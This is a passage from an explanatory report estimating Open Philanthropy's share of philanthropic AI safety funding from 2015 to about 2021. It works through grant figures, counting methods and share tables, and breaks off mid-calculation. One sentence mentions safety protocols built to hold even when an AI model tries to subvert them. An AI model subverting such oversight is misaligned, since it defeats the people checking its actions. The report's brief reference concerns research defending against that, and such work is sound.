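# Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding, 2015 to 2026

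## The funder, and what its share is a share of

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American grantmaking organisation that finds causes and recipients for the money of very wealthy donors. Its causes include malaria, farm animal welfare and, since 2015, AI safety, the effort to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for AI safety projects, calls it the biggest funder in the field "by far" in its regularly updated *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

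Turning "by far" into a percentage takes some care, and the percentage matters to anyone who worries about one donor shaping a field. A field that gets most of its money from one donor depends on that donor's preferences in research and politics, and if the donor changes its mind, organisations that nobody else is ready to fund can close. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that many leading grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from any single source.

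### Who pays and who decides

Most of the money comes from a married couple, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, and Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. In *Our Story*, they write that they set up a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, intending to give away the vast majority of their wealth. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient Giving had given away $7 billion by September 2026, most of it from the couple's fortune.

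The advice came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. In 2011 GiveWell opened a research arm, GiveWell Labs, that could consider any cause, and Good Ventures became its partner. The partnership became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and a separate company in June 2017 (Karnofsky, 2017, *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*). The 2014 name was meant to belong to neither partner, and Open Philanthropy (2014) already mentioned a possible split.

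In the early years, GiveWell employed all the project's staff and did the research, and Good Ventures decided what to fund. GiveWell's 2015 memo on the two partners' roles, *The Open Philanthropy Project*, says Tuna's job was to approve grants or, if they were large enough, send them to her grants team or board. An older post on Open Philanthropy's website also gives Good Ventures the "final call", and adds that GiveWell might approach other donors if it badly wanted a grant that Good Ventures did not.

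The 2017 split moved the staff into a limited liability company. A private foundation would have made running costs tax-deductible, but limited the time staff could spend on investments, lobbying groups and other recipients that are not charities. Moskovitz and Tuna took two of the five seats on the new company's board. GiveWell and the company have kept separate finances and boards since then, although GiveWell (2017) notes that Tuna and Hassenfeld each sit on both boards.

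Open Philanthropy therefore recommends grants, and another body usually pays them. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a staff member investigates a possible grantee and writes up the case, and senior colleagues decide whether to give "conditional approval". If they do, the recommendation goes to Good Ventures, to an affiliated grantmaking entity, or to a donor-advised fund (an account at a sponsoring charity, from which a donor recommends gifts). That body does the legal checks and makes the formal decision. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have eventually been funded.

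Good Ventures has had no full-time staff of its own, so it could hardly second-guess many recommendations. Good Ventures says that in 2023 it paid out $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation and only about $4 million on projects outside that partnership. The couple do still have a say over what kinds of work they fund. Good Ventures opts out of some opportunities that Open Philanthropy's staff consider outstanding, and Open Philanthropy gave certain conservative groups working on AI policy as an example of a possible bad fit for Good Ventures.

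When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, it also tried to rely less on a single donor, Good Ventures. It turned its programmes into funds that any large donor can join (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and its press release of the same day described a move from one main philanthropic partner to several. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million, roughly a fifth, of the more than $1 billion that the organisation directed in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Their share of its AI safety funding is probably lower, because outside money had gone mostly to global health by the time of the renaming, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

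The sensible numerator is every AI safety grant that Open Philanthropy recommends, whichever legal entity pays it. Adding up the Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy grant lists would count most of the money twice, since the same grants generally appear in both. This numerator excludes what Moskovitz gives by other routes. In 2026 he put $29.03 million into a grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose earlier rounds were funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. That money counts here as "other philanthropy", though a reader more interested in the couple's giving than the organisation's would move it to the numerator.

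### What counts as AI safety

Four kinds of work usually count as AI safety. Technical research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, or to keep them harmless if they do not. For example, Redwood Research, a long-standing grantee, develops safety protocols meant to work even when a model is trying to subvert them. Governance work covers laws, standards and the evidence behind them, such as the data on chips and AI investment that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compiles for officials. Security work includes preventing the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the system. Field-building pays for courses, fellowships and career changes to bring people into the other three kinds of work.

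Estimates of AI safety funding generally leave out near-term AI ethics (fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs). *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post last updated in January 2025 and one of the few attempts at a full count, justifies this by arguing that risks from far more advanced systems are more neglected and matter more in the long run. Many people who study algorithmic discrimination would dispute that ranking. But there is a reason to draw the same boundary whichever risks matter more. Open Philanthropy's AI programme is aimed at catastrophic risk, and dividing its grants by all spending on AI and society would show very little about who pays for work on catastrophic risk.

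General AI research is excluded for a similar reason, since much of it makes systems more capable without making them safer. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds both general AI research and safety work, and Manifund counts only the $10 million that went to safety in 2025. The boundary between the two is still unclear. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates academic funding at anywhere from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on how much related work is counted, with a best guess of about $1 million.

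### Three shares

Let A stand for Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving in a year, and P for all philanthropic giving to AI safety in that year, including A. Let G be government funding for AI safety, and C what AI companies spend on safety themselves. Then:

- philanthropic share = A ÷ P
- external share = A ÷ (P + G)
- total share = A ÷ (P + G + C)

Each denominator contains the one before it, so the percentages can only fall or stay level from top to bottom. The philanthropic share is the relevant one for a nonprofit wondering whether it could survive a refusal from Open Philanthropy. The external share also counts public money, which a university laboratory might apply for too. The total share comes closest to measuring how much of all safety work Open Philanthropy pays for, but its data are the weakest because companies rarely publish what their safety teams cost.

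### Four choices that move the number

Even the organisation's own figures depend heavily on scope. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The CEO's letter gives the technical safety team's giving alone as $46 million and $157 million. Giving therefore roughly doubled under the wider scope and more than tripled under the narrower one. The wording of the wider scope also leaves it unclear whether governance grants are included. Grant databases must likewise decide which grants count as AI safety. Manifund's database, Trace, relies mostly on AI to label grants by cause, and Manifund warns in the database's notes that the labels may be wrong.

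The year in which a grant counts also depends on whether one measures commitments or disbursements. A commitment counts in the year the funder decides to give the money, and a disbursement counts when the funder pays it. The difference is small for an ordinary grant paid all at once. In 2024, Coefficient Giving's median time from approval to payment ranged from 22 days for American nonprofits to 76 days for universities abroad, so only grants approved late in the year would fall in different years under the two measures. The difference is larger for big promises. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, had approved over $750 million of grants across all its programmes by late September 2026 and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report that Manifund cites. An even starker example comes from global health. Reid (2026), in *$3.5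 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures had promised $3.5 billion on 30 November 2026, all of which counts in 2026 by year of decision even though it is for recommendations in the following two years.

One can also spread a multi-year grant evenly over the years it covers, whatever the payment schedule. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave about $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which counts as either $11 million in 2021 or $2.2 million a year through 2025. Grants like this are the main reason its annual totals vary so much. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is getting $68 million over three years from a 2026 decision, or a little under $23 million a year if spread. When a funder is growing quickly, its new commitments exceed what its grantees have to spend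 that year, so counting by decision overstates the share of the funder that is growing fastest and making the longest grants. Spreading corrects for that, but only if one also knows the length of every other funder's grants.

The last difficulty is that regranted money can be counted more than once. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants from 2017 until it closed in August 2026, got about half its money from Open Philanthropy. A dollar of that money appears once as Open Philanthropy's grant to the LTFF and again as the LTFF's grant to a researcher. It could appear a third time because the LTFF, as it closed, put around $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a newer platform that allocates grants for several donors. Public funding can overlap in the same way. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024,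 of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. An external share that ignores this overlap counts the $5 million as both Open Philanthropy's money and public money.

Even if Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF are counted only once, they could be credited to either funder. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* credits the money to the LTFF, which picked the recipients. Crediting Open Philanthropy makes more sense if the concern is dependence on one source of money, since the LTFF could not have made those grants without it. The sums are modest in most years. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF $3.1 million, compared with about $46 million for all its AI safety grants. Manifund thinks the double counting in its own table doesn't change the overall picture.

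### One set of grants, many answers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a large funder standing in for Open Philanthropy makes three grants in one year. It promises $50 million to a technical research laboratory for five years' work, paying $20 million immediately and the rest in year three. It gives $20 million to a policy institute for one year. It also gives $10 million to a regranting fund, which passes all of it to technical researchers within the same year. All other philanthropic funders give a total of $40 million that year, all in one-year technical grants paid immediately.

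| How the grants are counted | Large funder ($m) | All philanthropy ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of work, commitments by year of decision, regrants once | 80 | 120 | 67% |
| Same, but regrants counted twice | 80 | 130 | 62% |
| Same, but technical research only | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Same, but regrants credited to the regranting fund | 70 | 120 | 58% |
| Same, but disbursements | 50 | 90 | 56% |
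| Same, but multi-year grants spread evenly | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| Technical research only, spread evenly, regrants credited to the fund | 10 | 60 | 17% |

Each choice alone changes the funder's share by 5 to 17 percentage points. Three of them together reduce it from two thirds of the field to one sixth, even when all the spending is reported accurately. If $30 million of government money is added to the first row, the external share is 80 ÷ 150, or 53%. If $50 million of company spending is added as well, the total share is 80 ÷ 200, or 40%.

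Suppose the large funder makes no new grants the next year and the others again give $40 million. The large funder's share is then zero if grants are counted in the year they are decided. It is 20% if they are spread evenly over their terms, which is closer to the laboratory's situation, since the five-year grant is still paying salaries there.

The following sections use the philanthropic share. They combine all four kinds of work, count commitments in the year of the decision, and count regranted money once, under the original funder where the records allow. Commitments are the better default mainly because Coefficient Giving reports its own AI safety totals that way and nearly all its approved grants are later funded. Other funders may not pay every grant they approve. The FTX Future Fund, which collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, may never have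 paid some of the grants on its list. Published grant lists also have gaps and delays, which Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* attributes partly to concerns about grantees' safety and privacy. Because one large multi-year commitment can greatly change a single year's figure, figures covering several years are more reliable.

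## 2015 to 2018: from one donor's gift to Open Philanthropy's first large grants

In 2014 two small organisations did almost all the world's AI safety work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, relied on private donations and pursued a technical agenda that had little to do with deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University worked mostly on broad questions about humanity's long-term prospects. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts their combined spending in 2014 at $1.75 million. The field was small enough for one rich donor to change its size in January 2015.

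### Musk's $10 million and Open Philanthropy's addition

That month the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run nonprofit in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Afterwards Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, pledged FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, more than five times what MIRI and FHI had spent the year before. FLI set aside about $6 million for a first round of grants. Nearly 300 applicants sought funding, and in July FLI chose 37 projects to share about $7 million, as Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*.

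The extra million came from Open Philanthropy. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy's staff read the first batch of applications with help from their adviser Dario Amodei, an AI researcher, and decided that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Around May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million. They attended the review panel's meeting in late June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had put in its strongest group.

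Open Philanthropy's grant also solved a scheduling problem. Musk's donation had to be paid out at $2 million a year for three years, but some applicants wanted money for only one or two years. Funding them from his donation would have used up the early years' money and left some of the later years' money unspent. The grant could cover these short projects. Open Philanthropy's staff also suggested that some applicants spread their budgets over a longer period, and many agreed.

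Open Philanthropy therefore paid for 16.5% of the first round (1.186 ÷ 7.186), or 10.6% counting Musk's whole pledge. Its influence on the round was probably larger than either figure, since its staff saw the proposals and knew which additional ones their money would fund. They thought it very unlikely that FLI would otherwise have funded those projects, though some might have found money elsewhere.

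One of the round's awards was £1 million for joint work at Oxford and Cambridge. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) credits this award to both Musk and Open Philanthropy. To avoid double counting, the shares below include only the original gifts, not FLI's awards.

### The Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate

In February 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, published the best estimate from that time of funding for the whole AI safety field. It added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. For organisations that also did other work, it estimated the relevant share from their mix of projects.

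The Centre tried to count money when the work happened rather than when a donor announced a grant. For FLI's 2015 awards, it assumed recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. For companies, it asked researchers how much of their time they spent on safety and assumed a cost of $300,000 per full-time researcher, including overheads and computing. It left out near-term AI policy and research on topics such as verification and transparency by people who did it for reasons other than safety.

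It sorted the spending by type of work. Technical research took place at MIRI, in universities (mostly with FLI's money) and at a few companies. FHI did most of the research on AI strategy, meaning policy and long-run questions. Outreach, ethics research and rationality training were newer and smaller. Strategy budgets grew by only about 20% in 2016, while the field's total budget doubled.

| Year | Estimated spending | Main reason for the change |
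|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | Almost entirely MIRI and FHI |
| 2015 | $3.28m | Growth at MIRI, first company researchers |
| 2016 | $6.56m | FLI's grantees start work, Google DeepMind hires |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5m | New university centres |

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites this estimate as about $9 million for 2017, but the Centre's own page gives $10.5 million. The difference matters little because the Centre called its 2017 numbers "a very loose guess". The Centre had not asked the new university centres how fast they could hire, and it left out FLI's next grant round and a planned centre under Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer in Montreal. The Center for Applied Rationality, which ran the rationality training, had not published its 2017 budget and might have accounted for more than a tenth of all spending.

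Company salaries also distort the totals. The Centre noted that a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in its figures, whether or not the research improved. It also admitted that it might still have counted some regranted money twice.

The larger difficulty in calculating Open Philanthropy's share is that these spending totals cover more than philanthropy. They include company salaries and, by 2016, some of Open Philanthropy's own money, so treating a whole year's total as other donors' giving probably overstates what they gave. Subtracting the amounts that clearly did not come from other donors gives a lower figure.

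For 2015, the high estimate of other giving is Musk's full $10 million plus all of the Centre's $3.28 million, assuming the Centre's figure includes no FLI grants. The low estimate is the $6 million of Musk's money that went into the first round, plus $1.75 million, assuming donors gave MIRI and FHI as much as they had in 2014. Open Philanthropy's $1.2 million is 8% of all giving on the high estimate and 13% on the low.

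### Berkeley, Montreal and the 2016 share

Open Philanthropy recommended under $20 million of grants across all its causes in 2015 and over $100 million in 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. About $11 million of the 2016 money was for AI. Musk, meanwhile, had turned his attention and much of his funding to OpenAI, the AI laboratory he helped to start. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder of similar size focused on the risks of advanced AI.

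Half of the $11 million went to launching the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced the grant of $5,555,550 over five years, or $1.1 million a year, on 29 August 2016. Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. According to Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant, his existing funding was much smaller: about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the American military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. Most of that was already committed. Russell had also applied for a large National Science Foundation grant, but Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the outcome. It knew of no other funder likely to offer substantial money soon.

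Open Philanthropy (2017) gave the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms $2.4 million over four years: $1.6 million to Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal and $800,000 to two professors at McGill University. The institute was already fairly well funded, and the grant was limited by how much more the researchers could use. Bengio said he could productively use another $400,000 a year for safety research, and Open Philanthropy gave him the full amount.

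The Montreal grant has at least three possible dates. Karnofsky's review counts it in 2016, when he and Tuna approved it. Good Ventures' *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* dates the award to May 2017, and Open Philanthropy's grant page gives July 2017. The review also counts a grant of about $2 million to FHI in 2016, but Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) dates it to March 2017. Counting both grants in 2017 reduces the 2016 total from $11 million to about $6.6 million.

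The high estimate of other giving for 2016 is the Centre's $6.56 million. That figure includes about $2.6 million from the FLI round, which is already counted in 2015, and possibly the $500,000 that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI. It also includes company researchers, though DeepMind hired most of its own only at the end of the year. The low estimate, about $3 million, leaves out all three and assumes the researchers cost around half a million dollars. These estimates put Open Philanthropy's share at 63% to 79% by date of decision, or 50% to 69% by award date, up from roughly a tenth in 2015.

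### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky puts that year's AI grants at about $40 million, so the OpenAI grant made up about three quarters of the total. Another $6.5 million went to technical research at MIRI, Berkeley and Percy Liang's lab at Stanford.

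The high estimate of other giving again comes from the Centre's $10.5 million forecast. That forecast includes about $2.2 million from FLI's 2015 round, perhaps $1.5 million for five or so company researchers, and presumably the $1.1 million a year that Open Philanthropy was paying Russell's centre. Subtracting these leaves a little under $6 million.

| Treatment of the OpenAI grant | Open Philanthropy's 2017 giving ($m) | Share if others gave $10.5m | Share if others gave $6m |
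|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant in 2017 | 40 | 79% | 87% |
| Spread over three years | 20 | 66% | 77% |
| Left out | 10 | 49% | 63% |

The first row follows the usual rule for multi-year grants, but it compares three years of promised funding for OpenAI with one year of spending by everyone else. The second row is fairer. Spreading the other large grants across years as well would hardly change it. MIRI's $3.75 million over three years would fall to $1.25 million, but earlier decisions to fund Berkeley and Montreal would add $1.7 million, leaving a total of about $19 million. Using award dates would add the Montreal and FHI grants to 2017 and raise the first row by one or two percentage points and the last by eight or nine.

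It is harder to decide whether the calculation should include the $30 million for OpenAI at all. The case for including it is that Open Philanthropy was paying for influence over an AI developer. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefits to come from a partnership with OpenAI, more than from the work the money would fund. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work jointly with another director. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and on future policy problems. Open Philanthropy thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any organisation working only on safety.

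The case against counting the grant as safety funding rests on how OpenAI spent its budget. Open Philanthropy wrote that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI, and the grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything. The Centre for Effective Altruism thought that OpenAI had at most about one and a half full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016. At $300,000 each, they would have cost $450,000 a year, less than a twentieth of Open Philanthropy's annual payment. OpenAI may well have hired more safety researchers afterwards, partly at Karnofsky's urging. Some people worried about AI risk go further and believe the grant funded work that increased the risk.

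Another reason to exclude Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is that if it counts as AI safety funding, Musk's gifts to OpenAI seemingly should too. If Musk and OpenAI's other donors gave it $30 million in 2017, a figure chosen only for illustration, adding those gifts to total AI safety funding would reduce Open Philanthropy's share from between 79% and 87% to about 50%, close to its share with OpenAI left out.

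For a safety nonprofit in 2017, the share without OpenAI is the more useful number, since money for OpenAI's general budget did not give the nonprofit more funders to choose from. Excluding OpenAI is also consistent with leaving out general AI research elsewhere. (Moskovitz's later stake in the AI company Anthropic raises a similar question, but it is an investment and not a grant.) Dependence on Open Philanthropy still looks substantial without the OpenAI grant. The new MIRI grant alone was worth $1.25 million a year, about 70% of MIRI's 2016 budget. Open Philanthropy said that it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding because OpenAI had other large sources, and that this was less true of its other AI grantees.

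### 2018, and the period as a whole

Karnofsky's reviews give no AI total for 2018, but the grants with published amounts add up to $1.5 million, so the total was at least that much. These grants were small: about $1,245,000 for seven doctoral students in the first class of the Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship, $159,000 for two other students, and $100,000 for AI Impacts, a forecasting group. The $1.5 million excludes a $250,000 grant for FLI's general budget, which Open Philanthropy's database lists under global catastrophic risks, not AI.

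A five-year, $55 million grant to launch Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology could be counted in either 2018 or 2019. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* lists it as the largest AI recommendation of 2018, but the centre opened in 2019. The grant dominates the figure for whichever year includes it.

Estimates of other donors' giving in 2018 are mostly guesswork, because the Centre for Effective Altruism made no forecast for that year, though it did warn of a possible "funding cliff" as the Future of Life Institute's first grants ran out. The institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records a second round of $2 million for ten projects, but Future of Life Institute (2018) states that this came from Musk's original $10 million, so it counts as new money in 2018 only if the 2015 figure left it out. If other donors otherwise gave as much as in 2017, their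 total is between $6 million and $12.5 million. Open Philanthropy's share is then 11% to 20% without the Georgetown grant and 82% to 90% with it.

Open Philanthropy's earlier grants were still paying for much of the field's work in 2018, so neither range describes that year very well. Spreading the grants of known length over their terms gives about $13 million for 2018, or 52% to 69% of the total. Without OpenAI, the figure is about $3.3 million, or 21% to 36%.

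Pooling the four years avoids having to assign the Montreal and FHI grants to either 2016 or 2017. If the Georgetown grant is counted in 2019, Open Philanthropy committed at least $53.7 million from 2015 to 2018, between 57% and 68% of philanthropic giving to AI safety. With the OpenAI grant removed from both totals, the figure is $23.7 million, or 37% to 49%. The table counts grants by year of decision, except where it shows the Georgetown grant separately.

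| Year | Open Philanthropy ($m) | Other philanthropy ($m) | Share | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | 7.8–13.3 | 8–13% | GiveWell; Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2016 | 11 | 3–6.6 | 63–79% | Karnofsky; Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2017, whole OpenAI grant | 40 | 6–10.5 | 79–87% | Karnofsky; Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2017, without OpenAI | 10 | 6–10.5 | 49–63% | Karnofsky; Centre for Effective Altruism |
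| 2018, without Georgetown | at least 1.5 | 6–12.5 | 11–20% | Open Philanthropy; Future of Life Institute; 2017 range carried forward |
| 2018, with Georgetown | at least 56.5 | 6–12.5 | 82–90% | As above, with Karnofsky for the year |

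## 2019 to 2021: a dominant funder and a few very large outside gifts

Open Philanthropy gave $63 million for AI in 2019 and $15 million in 2020, according to Dillon's *An analysis of Metaculus predictions of future EA resources, 2025 and 2030* (2021), which totals the grants database by cause. Its total giving fell much less, from $298 million to $271 million. The swing in AI funding was due to a single grant of $55 million over five years, which Open Philanthropy awarded to Georgetown University in January 2019 to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. Karnofsky had listed the grant under 2018, but the shares below use the award date.

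The rest of Open Philanthropy's AI giving in 2019 came to about $8 million. Around $2.3 million of that paid for a new class of doctoral students in the Open Phil AI Fellowship. Late in the year, Open Philanthropy listed $1.1 million for safety research at Berkeley.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* attributes the size of the CSET grant partly to the long commitment that a new centre needs. Open Philanthropy was also betting on the centre's director, Jason Matheny, who had run the American intelligence agencies' research organisation, and it planned to reconsider its support if he left. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains that yearly spending on AI policy depended on staff time and on which opportunities turned up.

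### An estimate smaller than one grant

The main estimate of funding for the whole field in 2019 comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. It put AI funding at about $40 million a year, a tenth of all the money given by effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good they can). The CSET grant alone was about $15 million larger than this annual estimate.

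80,000 Hours got the $40 million figure by averaging Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017, 2018 and 2019. The figure therefore includes $18.3 million, a third of the CSET grant, and $10 million, a third of the 2017 OpenAI grant. Together these amounts make up about 70% of the figure, so it describes a typical year around 2018 better than it describes 2019.

Open Philanthropy's AI grants were about $40 million in 2017, at least $1.5 million in 2018 and $63 million in 2019, an average of roughly $35 million a year. Subtracting that from 80,000 Hours' total for AI safety leaves about $5 million a year from other donors. 80,000 Hours had added up donations from the medium-sized donors it knew of, rounded up, and guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to long-term causes and effective altruism itself. It then divided that money among causes based on its impressions, and called the result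 especially uncertain.

If half of the $30 million went to AI, other donors gave $15 million. That is probably too high, because the $30 million also had to cover biosecurity, other global catastrophes and the running of the effective altruism movement, but it is a reasonable upper limit.

80,000 Hours left out donors who do not give as part of effective altruism. One of them, the Hewlett Foundation, gave CSET $2 million in November 2019 for two years of work on AI and cybersecurity (Hewlett Foundation, *Georgetown University*). If Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET counts as AI safety funding, Hewlett's should too.

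| Treatment of the CSET grants | Open Philanthropy's 2019 giving ($m) | Other giving ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted in full in 2019 | 63 | 7–17 | 79–90% |
| Spread over their terms | 19 | 6–16 | 54–76% |
| Left out | 8 | 5–15 | 35–62% |

### Whether CSET's research is AI safety

Open Philanthropy expected governments to make important decisions about AI and wanted officials to have good advice. It thought people in national security often cared too much about keeping a technological lead. A lead does not prevent accidents, and a race to get one could make accidents more likely or tempt a country to strike first in a crisis. Open Philanthropy believed Matheny was unusually alert to these risks, and it expected no better chance to inform policymakers about them for some time.

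Open Philanthropy also judges policy work by its likely effects, even if the people doing it have more immediate concerns in mind. Its AI governance programme looks for anything that improves the odds of a good outcome from AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. On that basis, Open Philanthropy rates its CSET grant as more than 90% AI governance and its OpenAI grant as somewhere between 35% and 90%.

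CSET's stated aims are less obviously about safety. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence, Policy Comes to Georgetown* described it as a source of analysis on how new technologies affect national security. CSET planned to track technology in countries that matter to American policymakers, brief officials and train people for policy jobs. A think tank with no interest in catastrophic risk could have had the same plans. Open Philanthropy saw ways the grant might do harm, for instance by drawing officials' attention to AI and prompting regulation too early.

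The denominator may also be incomplete. If policy research counts because of its likely effects, other foundations' grants for research on AI and security should count too, whoever received them. The Hewlett grant is easy to find because it went to CSET, but any similar grants to other think tanks are missing from the $7 million to $17 million.

CSET's work fits the usual definition of AI governance, so it belongs in Open Philanthropy's total. But 79% to 90% is probably an overestimate, because the search for comparable grants from other donors has been much less thorough. The 35% to 62% range would have been more useful to a technical researcher looking for money in 2019, since CSET's funding was never open to them.

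### Jaan Tallinn's fund, and 2020

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a new funder that did not depend on Open Philanthropy, appeared in 2019. Until then, the nonprofit Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) had been making grants to organisations with Jaan Tallinn's money. *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking* announced that BERI would stop making these grants and that Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had co-founded BERI, would oversee the handover. Critch then set up SFF with Tallinn's support. According to SFF, its first money was a grant of about $2 million from BERI, which had got it from Tallinn, so the same dollars can appear in Tallinn's, BERI's and SFF's records.

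The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund" because its main job is to help other people decide where to give. Six recommenders took part in its round at the end of 2019. In SFF's method, each recommender estimates how valuable each additional dollar would be to an applicant. A spreadsheet then simulates what would happen if the funders trusted the recommenders with different amounts of money, and the funders use the results to decide the grants (SFF, *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2019). Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, joined Tallinn as a funder in the second half of 2020 (SFF, *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2020).

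A copy of SFF's homepage kept by Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, gives totals of $2 million for 2019, $5 million for 2020 and $20 million for 2021. These totals cover all of SFF's causes, including some outside AI.

The LTFF was smaller still. Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists a round of grants totaling $875,150, and its *August 2019* (2019) lists one totaling $415,697. The fund spent $1.4 million in 2020, according to its *May 2021* (2021). Together the two funds gave roughly $6.5 million that year across all causes. Adding private donors to MIRI and others, and subtracting grants unrelated to AI, probably puts giving from sources other than Open Philanthropy within the 2019 range of $5 million to $15 million. Open Philanthropy's $15 million would then be 50% to 75% of philanthropic giving to AI safety in 2020.

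The only estimate of the field's size from that year is very broad. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote in his book *The Precipice* that the world was spending between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites this range for 2020. Giving of $20 million to $30 million fits within it, but the range is too wide to narrow down Open Philanthropy's share, because $15 million is 30% of the upper figure and more than the lower one. The lower figure also looks too small if policy research counts, since CSET alone had about $11 million a year to spend.

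The fall from 2019 to 2020 would have looked very different to people in the field, because CSET received no new AI grant from Open Philanthropy in 2020 but was still spending its earlier one. Adding $11 million for CSET to Open Philanthropy's 2020 giving, and $1 million for Hewlett's grant to other funders' giving, gives Open Philanthropy a share of 62% to 81%.

### Open Philanthropy's total for 2021

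Three grants dominated 2021. Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records a further $38.92 million over three years. The Center for Human-Compatible AI received a five-year renewal of its 2016 grant. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives the amount as $11,955,246 after an update in 2024, slightly more than the $11 million in some older sources. The renewal came to about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the annual amount of the original grant.

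A news report on CSET's website puts the August award at $42 million, but only $38.92 million of that counts as AI funding. The rest is a separate $3.33 million that Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists for a biosecurity project at CSET in the same month.

Dillon's figures stop partway through 2021, and the grants named above give only a minimum. That minimum is $61 million after adding $1.5 million for Percy Liang's lab, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*, and $1 million for that year's fellowships.

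A full total can be worked out from *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants*, a statistical analysis from 2022. It covers the 107 grants that Open Philanthropy's website labelled as AI risk and fits a straight line to their yearly totals from 2015 to 2021. The line rises by $9.34 million a year after inflation. The slope of a line through seven yearly totals is a weighted sum of those totals, divided by 28. The weights run from −3 for 2015, through 0 for 2018, to +3 for 2021. Since every other total with a nonzero weight is already known, at least approximately, one can solve for 2021:

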